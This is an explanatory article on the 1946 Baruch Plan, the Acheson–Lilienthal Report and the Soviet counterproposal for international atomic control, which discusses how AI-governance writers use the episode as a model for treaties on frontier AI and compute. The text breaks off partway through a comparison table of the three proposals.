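# The Baruch Plan and the Postwar Attempt at International Atomic Control as a Model for AI Governance Scenarios

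## What was the postwar window, and why do AI writers return to it?

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over atomic energy. The plan was named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and it would have given them up in fixed stages as controls took effect in other countries. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

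In the 1940s, officials and scientists used "international control" of atomic energy to mean binding international rules, or an international body, for atomic weapons, the materials in them and the plants that produce those materials. Many people who now write about artificial intelligence see those years as a window, a limited period when an agreement on control was possible, as it had not been before and would not be afterwards. Calling those years a window implies that agreement was within reach in 1946, which the record of the talks gives some reason to doubt.

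### The bomb and its first demonstration

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. In 1945 bomb designers had two materials that would do this fast enough, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and both were very hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically nearly identical, so separating the two takes huge and delicate machinery. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Top Secret Laboratory* recalls that physicists saw this difficulty as both good and bad news, because it would slow Germany down but also make an American bomb slower and more expensive to build. Plutonium-239 is practically absent from nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from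 the radioactive fuel.

The United States tried both routes at once. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes an industrial complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where engineers ran three different technologies side by side to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235), and another at Hanford, Washington, with production reactors and separation plants for plutonium. No other country had anything like them in 1945. But scientists around the world knew by the start of the war that a bomb was possible in theory, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which has become the standard study of the episode for people who work on AI.

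Uranium ore seemed scarce as well. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, names the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia as two of the few known sources of weapons-quality ore. Geologists found in the 1950s that uranium was far more plentiful. In 1946, however, it was reasonable to think that monitoring a few mines and a few enormous plants would cover every way of making a bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study behind Baruch's proposal, started from that assumption.

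The public learned of the atomic bomb and the project that built it on the same day, 6 August 1945. President Harry Truman was crossing the Atlantic on the cruiser *Augusta* when he received word that Hiroshima had been hit. The White House released the news to the press at 11 a.m. Eastern time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006). The statement, which Teaching American History reprints as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, disclosed two large plants, 125,000 workers at the peak of construction and a cost of two billion dollars. Most of the workers had not known what they were producing, and they saw large quantities of material going into the plants and nothing coming out.

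The bombing of Hiroshima first showed governments and publics what the new technology could do, and it changed what officials were willing to discuss. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt that August, to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was built. Neither acted on his advice. By December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, the American Secretary of State was taking a plan for international control to Moscow.

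### From Trinity to the Soviet test

The dates below come mostly from the chronology that Zaidi and Dafoe compiled.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico (the Trinity test) |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan announces its surrender on 15 August |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada issue a joint declaration on atomic energy |
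| 16–26 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, agree to set up a UN commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission |
| March 1946 | Acheson's committee completes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counterproposal, a ban on atomic weapons |
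| 1 and 25 July 1946 | The United States tests two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll |
| End of December 1946 | Ten members of the Commission vote for the American proposal; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb |

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted a little over four years. Nobody in 1945 knew how long it would last, and estimates varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said twenty years in May 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe trace his confidence to a belief that the United States could corner the world's high-grade uranium and thorium. The shorter the expected lead, the more reason the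 United States had to negotiate at once.

The Soviet test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected, according to William Burr, who directs a nuclear documentation project at the National Security Archive in Washington. Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949 and said the government had always expected other nations to develop the bomb eventually (Truman Library, 1949).

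### The veto and the UN Atomic Energy Commission

The United Nations was a few months old when it took up the question of atomic energy. The two organs that mattered here were the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and the much smaller Security Council, which has the main responsibility for peace and security. In 1946 the Council had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

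Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, procedural decisions in the Security Council need nine votes from any members. The Charter text at the University of Michigan Law School notes that the number was seven in 1946. All other decisions need the same number of votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. One permanent member can therefore veto a non-procedural measure by voting against it, even if every other member supports it.

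At Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets accepted the American idea of an atomic commission with surprisingly little argument. According to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*, they agreed that the General Assembly would create the commission, as the Americans wanted, but insisted that it report to the Security Council and answer to it on security matters. Most members of the Assembly leaned towards the United States, whereas in the Council the Soviet Union could veto anything it disliked.

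The change went into the founding resolution, the first that the Assembly ever passed. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 January 1946 with 47 votes in favour and none against, while four states did not vote. The Soviet delegate praised it as the first important act of the new organisation's joint work for peace, according to a document in the National Library of New Zealand. The resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, gave seats to every member of the Security Council and to Canada, twelve states in all at the time, and asked them for specific proposals on four matters:

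- the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, as far as necessary to keep its use peaceful;
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- inspection and other safeguards to protect states that complied against states that cheated.

The work was to proceed in stages, with the success of each building enough confidence for the next. The resolution did not specify what each stage would contain or who would have to give something up first.

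The Commission could only study and recommend, and its recommendations went to the Security Council, where any permanent member could block them. Observers therefore read the two abstentions in the ten-to-none vote of December 1946 as a veto in effect. The Commission is easy to confuse with two other bodies. The Atomic Development Authority was the strong international body that the Americans proposed but that was never created. The US Atomic Energy Commission was a domestic agency that took over the Manhattan Project's plants in January 1947. Talks continued without result, the UN Commission fell idle in 1949, and the United Nations formally dissolved it in 1952.

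### The plot that AI writers take from the episode

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. One example is Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, withheld from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run such models. In many proposals, it has the role that uranium and the large plants had in 1946. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Persuasion magazine's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, which also recounts the Mythos episode, adds that such systems would act on their own and could overpower a country's security institutions.

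AI is often compared to the atomic bomb. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, calls the analogy well worn and notes its use by academics, technology executives and the UN Secretary-General. *Късметът може да изчезне* ("Luck may run out"), a Bulgarian summary on Dnes.bg of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, gives some of the better-known examples. Elon Musk has described AI as far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends a history of the Manhattan Project to his staff and compares himself to Leo Szilard, one of its physicists. Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI.

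Altman's example, the Agency, dates from 1957, and Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority that the Americans had wanted in 1946. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also takes the Agency as a model, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States made both arrangements after several of them already had the bomb. In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, so other states had nothing to dismantle.

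Zaidi and Dafoe chose the episode for roughly this reason. They call it a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people inside the state that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They argue that for such radical ideas to get a hearing, the technology must be spectacularly disruptive and there must be a sense of rupture or crisis in international affairs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how researchers use the comparison. It finds that they mostly draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure, while the boldness of the proposals widens their sense of what AI governance could include.

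Outside the research literature the story tends to be simpler, and it has four steps:

1. A first demonstration shows the world what the technology can do.
2. For a limited time afterwards, one side is far ahead, or all sides are alarmed.
3. Somebody uses that time to offer global control.
4. The others accept, or they refuse and a race begins.

*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the 1940s from Hiroshima through the American monopoly and the fear that came with it to the Baruch Plan and then the arms race. It treats the Soviet test of 1949 as the event that closed the window for a central atomic authority, and it places humanity at a similar crossroads with superintelligent AI. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian, made the same comparison in an interview with Summerscales, asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

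Campaigners mostly want to repeat the postwar attempt at international control and get a different outcome. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, says the group aims to succeed where the 1946 plan did not by using a better way of making treaties. An article in *Persuasion* calls for an international ban on superintelligence and warns that the window for action is narrow and closing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a full draft text, with commentary and a staged path from the present to the finished agreement. Scenario writers can choose the outcome. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project imagines a world that holds off superintelligence until 2040, after an earlier scenario in which the race ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

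The plot depends heavily on its second step, which can rest on either of two premises. The first is that one actor has a unilateral advantage, a power that its rivals lack and cannot quickly match. That actor can offer to give up its lead in return for rules that bind everyone, and it may also be able to press the others into signing. It can do this only until a rival catches up, which is why the guesses of Bush, Conant and Groves were so important.

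The second premise is shared alarm. The parties, including the leader, fear the technology itself enough to prefer common limits to a race that any of them might win. This fear does not require anyone to be ahead, and it can fade or give way to other quarrels without any change in who has the weapon. The fear was widespread among Americans in late 1945 and 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many believed any future major war would be atomic, wiping out cities and killing millions.

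A lead in a technology and alarm about it can occur separately, though they are easy to conflate because the atomic bomb produced both within a few weeks in 1945. A company or state might gain a commanding lead in AI without frightening anyone, or an accident might frighten every government when several of them were equally advanced.

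## What did the Acheson–Lilienthal Report propose?

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body should own and run every operation that could lead to an atomic bomb, starting with uranium mining. States and private firms would handle all other atomic energy work. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote the report, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, in a little over seven weeks.

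### The authors and their task

On 7 January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee of five under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them only to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government", so that the future American representative on the UN commission could use the results. At their first meeting, a week later, the five decided that they could not judge safeguards without a plan for international control, and that the other delegations would expect the American representative to bring one.

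A board of five consultants drafted the report. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency that had supplied the Manhattan Project with electricity. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne a vice president of General Electric. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only physicist, and Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), a set of course notes, names him as the key author. The other four were company or utility executives, which may help explain why the board proposed something closer to a large industrial corporation than to a police force.

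The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, engineers and geologists. According to the introduction to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, they expected at first to set out the strengths and weaknesses of several options without recommending one. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. Acheson's committee argued over two drafts before it sent the final text to Byrnes on 17 March. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy, and the consultants called it "a place to begin".

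The consultants took three premises from the joint declaration of November 1945: atomic bombs were destructive on a new scale, no adequate military defence against them existed, and no single nation could keep a monopoly on them. They admitted that the third was controversial. Nuclear Policy 101 instead disputes their inference that, without a defence, whoever attacked first would win. A country whose bombs survive a first strike can retaliate, and that prospect may deter the attack. If so, the consultants overstated the danger and asked for stricter controls than it required. Their case against relying on inspectors does not depend on whether the first attacker would win.

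### Why inspecting national plants would fail

The consultants rejected their initial idea, which was also many people's first thought in 1945, of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check that nobody was making one. They gave it up because producing atomic power and making a bomb require mostly the same steps. A reactor that makes heat from natural uranium also makes plutonium. If a treaty allowed every country to run such reactors and banned only the last step toward a bomb, inspectors would have to judge what the owners of a lawful plant intended to do with the plutonium.

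Relying on inspection alone was difficult partly for technical reasons. Material could be diverted at any stage between mine and weapon, so inspectors would have to watch every stage of every production route and know each plant as well as its operators did. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, since its inspectors could not look for a process whose principle they did not know.

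The consultants thought the human difficulties were worse. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report cites an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would be foreigners, and they would check accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

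The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called rivalry between states the heart of the difficulty. A government that suspects another of cheating has a reason to start a secret atomic programme, even if both signed the agreement in good faith. Each inspection would be an official expression of that suspicion.

The consultants considered inspection vital to any system of control, but rejected it as the sole safeguard over plants that remained in national hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency now uses the methods they turned down, according to an account from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants.

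### Dangerous and safe activities

An international monopoly on all atomic activities would have removed the rivalry, but the consultants thought it would be hard to live under and that the irritation might eventually erode support for the whole system. They wanted the Authority to own only what security required, so they needed a way to distinguish dangerous activities from the rest.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report started with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Without it, nobody could make an atomic explosive. The report also proposed controlling thorium, in case some uranium escaped control. Thorium is slightly more abundant, but it is useful only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. The consultants knew that both elements were widespread, but they accepted geologists' advice, later overturned, that rich deposits occurred only under very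 special conditions. The report claimed only that a control system based on these two materials had a reasonable prospect of staying valid for a decade or two.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with minor alterations could solve, any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous even in a country with no other atomic facilities. The report's chapter on the subject groups atomic activities as follows.

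| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces plutonium |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to a weapon |
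| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Contributes nothing to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors on spoiled ("denatured") fuel | Safe | Too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe under some supervision | Turning one reactor's fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years |

The consultants called the power reactors "more marginal", but they had to class them as safe to leave a real industry open to states and companies. The Authority's dangerous reactors would make the fuel for them and generate about as much power as the safe reactors did. The Authority would therefore own about half of all atomic power, and the other half would be open to competition. The consultants expected the classification to change with new knowledge, so they wanted the Authority's charter to include a way of moving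 an activity from one class to the other.

### Why the Authority had to be an owner

The Atomic Development Authority was to be a United Nations agency under a charter ratified by governments. It would survey the world for uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own everything they produced. It would also build and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, take over those already standing at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and do research on explosives. It would lease denatured fuel to states under licence. It could also supply them with electricity from its own reactors, delivered at the plant, and each government would decide how to distribute and use it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no other kind of weapon attracted proposals of this sort in the 1940s.

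Ownership by the Authority would make cheating easier to detect. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out where the ore will go. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls such a mine a "red light", and the same reasoning applies to a reactor. The report concedes that a determined state might hide any one installation, but argues that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would need too many large and unusual undertakings for anyone to hide them all.

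The consultants also wanted the Authority to do the work itself so that its staff would learn what to look for. Separation plants, they wrote, would probably always be as large and use as much power as those at Oak Ridge, though this was "not a law of nature". If someone found a smaller and cheaper method, the Authority should be the first to know. The consultants expected interesting work to attract good people as well. They compared a body that only policed with the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and one that did development work with the airlines, which had no trouble finding talented young staff.

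Much of the inspection would then happen during routine work, because engineers visiting a leased reactor to give technical advice would see what was going on there. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned to let it in. The consultants suggested the court procedure as an idea for further study.

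Public ownership would reduce inspection but not eliminate it. To find illegal mines, the Authority's geologists would need the right to enter every country and to return to any region when new knowledge warranted it. That alone was a large demand to make of a closed state like the Soviet Union.

### What happens if a state seizes a plant

The Authority would have no territory of its own, so any state hosting its plants might seize them. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report acknowledged that while the only such plants were American, other nations would have to rely for their security on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. It therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", probably under a plan written into the charter. The United Nations might guard the plants, but the guard would be little more than a token.

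Suppose the Authority runs plutonium reactors and an extraction plant in country A, and similar plants in countries B and C. Country A's army then overpowers the guards and sends the foreign staff home.

If A interferes with an international plant, B and C know at once. They need no evidence that A is building a bomb, because the interference is itself the violation. The consultants expected it to act as an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" to the public as well as to governments.

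A now holds the reactors and any material on the site. If the Authority has followed its rules, the stock is as small as good engineering allows, and much of it is denatured or too dilute for a bomb. A also has no lawful bomb factory, since making weapons was one of the dangerous activities closed to all states. To get a bomb, it still has to run the plant, extract plutonium and assemble the weapon. Meanwhile, B and C can take over the plants on their own soil and start to arm, or act against A, separately or together.

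The consultants thought that A would need "a year or more" to produce enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war, though it might have a first bomb sooner. The published report gives no calculation for this figure and says that some facts had to be left out for secrecy. It also promises this security only to "the major powers". A small country with no plant on its territory would get the warning but would have nothing to take over.

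The year of warning after a seizure would not by itself stop country A. The consultants wrote that other nations could use it to take all possible measures of defence, but they did not say that anyone would be obliged to act. If nobody did, the seizure would start an arms race in which the main rivals began roughly level and knew when it had started. The consultants would have considered that a partial success, because the plan was meant chiefly to prevent a surprise atomic attack. The drawback was that the Authority would build plants capable of supplying bombs in countries that had no such plants.

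### Denaturing and why it did not hold

Denaturing an atomic explosive means mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture still works as reactor fuel but works poorly or not at all as a bomb. For uranium-235, the obvious denaturant is uranium-238. For plutonium-239, the denaturants are the heavier isotopes plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which emit neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully compressed, and the explosion then fizzles. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the denaturant, so recovering the explosive requires an isotope separation plant of the general type at Oak Ridge.

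The proposal relied heavily on denaturing, which would let the Authority lease fuel to any country and let a commercial power industry grow outside the monopoly. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. The consultants were more cautious than this reception suggested. They wrote that denatured material could not be used in a weapon by any method then known unless the denaturant was removed. They doubted that a better weapon design could get around this, and said that it would take a major scientific effort. They added that developments that did not seem impossible in principle might change this.

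Reporters and the public took denaturing as a guarantee, and secrecy kept the experts from explaining the details. Groves convened twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and the State Department issued their clarification in a press release on 9 April, twelve days after the report came out. They wrote that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. In some cases a bomb made from denatured material would still work, though with much less power. A country that wanted to remove the denaturant would probably need one to three years to build the plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If such a plant might already exist, it would be "unwise to rely on denaturing" for even one year's delay. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as part of the larger plan.

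Later experience weakened the case for denaturing. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that weapon designers had considered hollow cores and "levitated" cores (which have a gap around them) before the Trinity test, but judged both too risky for the first bombs. American tests in the late 1940s proved these designs, which could overcome the problem of early ignition. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors, in which the spoiling isotopes can make up as much as 40 percent, was therefore no longer safe to distribute. Zaidi and Dafoe write in a footnote that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. That is fair for plutonium, but uranium diluted with uranium-238 is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again, so denaturing uranium gives protection only as long as nobody has an enrichment plant.

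The plan depended on plutonium because the consultants thought uranium was scarce. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that they expected too little uranium-235 to supply a power industry, which would run instead on plutonium bred from uranium-238. Without effective denaturing, those reactors would count as dangerous. The Authority would then have had to own nearly the whole power industry or leave plutonium in national plants under inspection, the arrangement the consultants had started by rejecting. Stocks they counted as harmless would also have been useful to a state that seized them, and the warning time would have been shorter than the year they expected.

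### The transition

The consultants divided the transition from the American monopoly to full international control into a period of negotiation, before the Authority existed, and several years in which the Authority would take over its duties one by one. They left most of the order open, but the Authority had to begin with raw materials, because every later control depended on knowing where the uranium was. It would also need some research laboratories early. Production plants would follow, and explosives would come last.

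The United States was to disclose its secrets at a matching pace. In the letter accompanying Barnard and colleagues' report, Acheson's committee described at least four points at which the country would have to disclose more.

| Point in the transition | What the United States discloses |
|---|---|
| The UN and national legislatures discuss the plan | Mostly theoretical facts that delegates need in order to judge whether it can work |
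| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge |
| The Authority is ready to run industrial plants | The technology and practical know-how of production |
| The Authority is ready to do research on explosives | How to build the bomb |

The committee estimated that a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build atomic weapons within five years might save up to a year by learning what the first disclosure contained. It seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could manage such a programme in five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after the letter.

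Much of the material for that first disclosure was going to be released anyway. In December 1945 a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the project's secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep until effective international control existed. According to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the UN talks would need nothing from the last group and only about a third of the middle one. The report warned against withholding too much, since an Authority with too little information might never start working.

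Under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's plan, the United States would keep its plants, stockpiles and experienced staff through the early steps, and some of the dangerous plants would remain on American soil even at the end. The report said the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. Its criteria for a sound plan required that failure leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared to any other nation.

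### What the report left open

The consultants treated whether the controls would work and whether other governments would accept them as separate questions. They wrote that the order and speed of most steps "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect their operation, so they left the timetable to the diplomats. This separation is hard to maintain, because if one side refused to sign the schedule, there would be no Authority. The talks of 1946 ran into this difficulty.

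The timetable's largest omission was when the United States would give up its existing bombs, which it would have to do at some stage because no nation would legally own atomic weapons at the end of the process. Acheson's committee insisted that the plan did not oblige the country to stop making bombs when it put forward the proposal, or even when the Authority opened. The American government would decide that later, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation". Until then, the Soviet government could have been admitting foreign geologists while the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford went on producing material for American bombs.

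The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also proposed no penalties. It described in detail how the world would learn of a violation, but left the response to unnamed nations, which could take "appropriate action" alone or together. It suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It did not discuss the veto, which a permanent member could have used to shield its own violation.

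According to Y-12, Truman appointed Baruch on 17 March 1946, the date on Acheson's letter, to lead the American side at the United Nations. Baruch thought that a treaty without punishments was worth little. His most visible changes to the plan concerned penalties and the veto.

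## What did Baruch change, and what did the Soviet Union offer instead?

Baruch kept most of the international Authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had designed and added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons first and work out the checks afterwards. Over six months of talks, the two sides moved closer on inspection but never agreed on the veto or on whether the ban or the checks should come first.

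### Why Truman chose Baruch

In the spring of 1946 Congress was still arguing about who should control atomic energy at home, and many members wanted strict limits on releasing information. Truman needed a negotiator they would trust with the secret. He chose Baruch, a wealthy 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the Congressional Research Service, concludes that Truman hoped Baruch's reputation would give the administration more room to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. In return, the committee received a written assurance that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

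Baruch did not want to present a plan that other people had written. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which he thought would reduce him to a "messenger boy", and he accepted the post only after Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his views would count. Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much power he had been promised. He chose mainly businessmen for his delegation, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls.

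The people who had designed the plan did not help negotiate it. According to Wu, Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under Baruch, partly because they wanted to stay free to disagree with him. Hancock did not want the consultants, and complained that scientists carried the "inelasticity" of their work into politics. The two groups met a few times that spring.

After several months Baruch accepted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. According to the Department of Energy history, his one major change concerned enforcement; the report's authors had deliberately left out penalties because proposing them would suggest that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union.

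### The changes in the speech of 14 June

Baruch opened the Commission's first meeting by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech, which Atomic Archive reprints in full, differs from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in its treatment of punishment, the veto, raw materials and mining.

**Punishment.** Baruch wanted the treaty to name offences and attach penalties to them in advance. He listed five:

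- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the negotiators and asked that they be as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, which were then under way. The Nazi leaders on trial there were in custody because Germany had lost the war. Baruch did not explain in his speech how anyone would arrest the leaders of an undefeated great power, or who would carry out the other penalties.

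Baruch wanted penalties fixed early because a violator might be able to build a bomb quickly. He said a country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had used a similar estimate to reassure governments that they would have time to respond, but Baruch thought a year was too short for governments to debate what to do.

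A permanent member of the Security Council could break an atomic treaty and then veto its own punishment. Baruch said that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He limited this demand to atomic energy and did not say whether it would require amending the UN Charter.

One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to collect complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch argued that no one could draw up fair plans for producing and distributing these materials until everyone had that information. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had also put raw materials first, so Baruch changed the emphasis more than the principle. But his version made it more explicit that the Soviet government would have to reveal its uranium deposits near the start of the process.

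**Mining and refining.** The consultants had wanted the Authority to run the mines and refineries and to own what they produced. Baruch asked for "dominion" over the materials and said the form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. He also wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. A mining company might therefore keep running its mine under the Authority's supervision.

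With this concession to mine owners, Baruch gave up the consultants' simple rule that any mine outside the Authority's hands was a violation. Inspectors would instead have to find out whether a mine had permission and where its ore went. He kept the simpler rule for later steps in production, where the Authority would manage every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities and own the product.

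Baruch was more definite about the existing American bombs than Acheson's committee, which had left the question to a later decision. He promised that once an adequate system of control was operating and the punishments were in place, bomb production would stop, the treaty would settle the disposal of existing bombs, and the Authority would receive full information on producing atomic energy. Wu's summary has the United States giving up its bombs as soon as the Authority exists, but the speech sets a later and vaguer point. Baruch gave no date, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which meant that Congress would have a say.

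Baruch went further and said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it would need protection against other weapons, such as gas and bacteria, and perhaps against war itself. Some officials thought he was taking on too much. Doyle (1946), a State Department official, advised Acheson in a memorandum soon afterwards to limit the talks to the functions of an atomic authority. Doyle thought it unwise to raise enforcement yet, and clearly unwise to move on to general disarmament.

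Most American newspapers liked the speech. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even the isolationist *New York Daily News*, which would have preferred an arms race, said that if there had to be a plan, this was the best one. The delegates also applauded, but many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

### Gromyko's proposal of 19 June

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, reversed the order of the American plan. States would first agree to outlaw atomic weapons and only then consider how to make sure everyone complied. He argued that the secret of atomic energy could not remain the property of one country or group of countries, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the meeting.

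Gromyko submitted the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which is three pages long in the version the United Nations circulated. States would promise never to use atomic weapons and to forbid making or storing them. They would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect and, within six months, pass laws with severe punishments for violators. A second resolution proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on ways of securing compliance, including sanctions.

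If the convention had taken effect on 1 January 1947, its members would have had to destroy all their bombs by the end of March and outlaw making new ones by the end of June. These duties were the same for every state, but only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The convention did not require any inspection of mines or plants by the June deadline. If a government built a bomb in secret, that same government would have been responsible for enforcing the law against it.

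The United States would still have had some protection, because the Soviet draft did not require it to close Oak Ridge or Hanford. With those plants and their experienced staff, it could have rebuilt its stockpile sooner than any other country could have made a first bomb. But it would have lost its finished weapons and its main source of bargaining power, and gained no way of knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union.

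Other delegates challenged Gromyko on enforcement in July. He repeated that nations would punish violators within their own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by citing failed agreements on the conduct of war, including the ban on poisoning wells, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. At the end of the month, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported, Gromyko said that his critics had misread him and that the Soviet plan assumed the Security Council would act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. Under the Soviet plan, however, a great power could still veto sanctions against itself.

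Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet atomic diplomacy whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko's proposals stated a few principles, were deliberately vague about the form control would take, and did not amount to a plan. That judgement fits the June 1946 proposals well, although the Soviet position later became more detailed.

The three proposals compare as follows.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
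|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns what | The Authority owns mines, refineries and all dangerous plants; states and firms own the rest | The Authority controls dangerous plants and owns their product; control of mines varies | States keep their mines and plants |
| Who inspects | The Authority, mostly while running plants and advising others | The Authority, with a right of access | Nobody at first; a committee studies the question |
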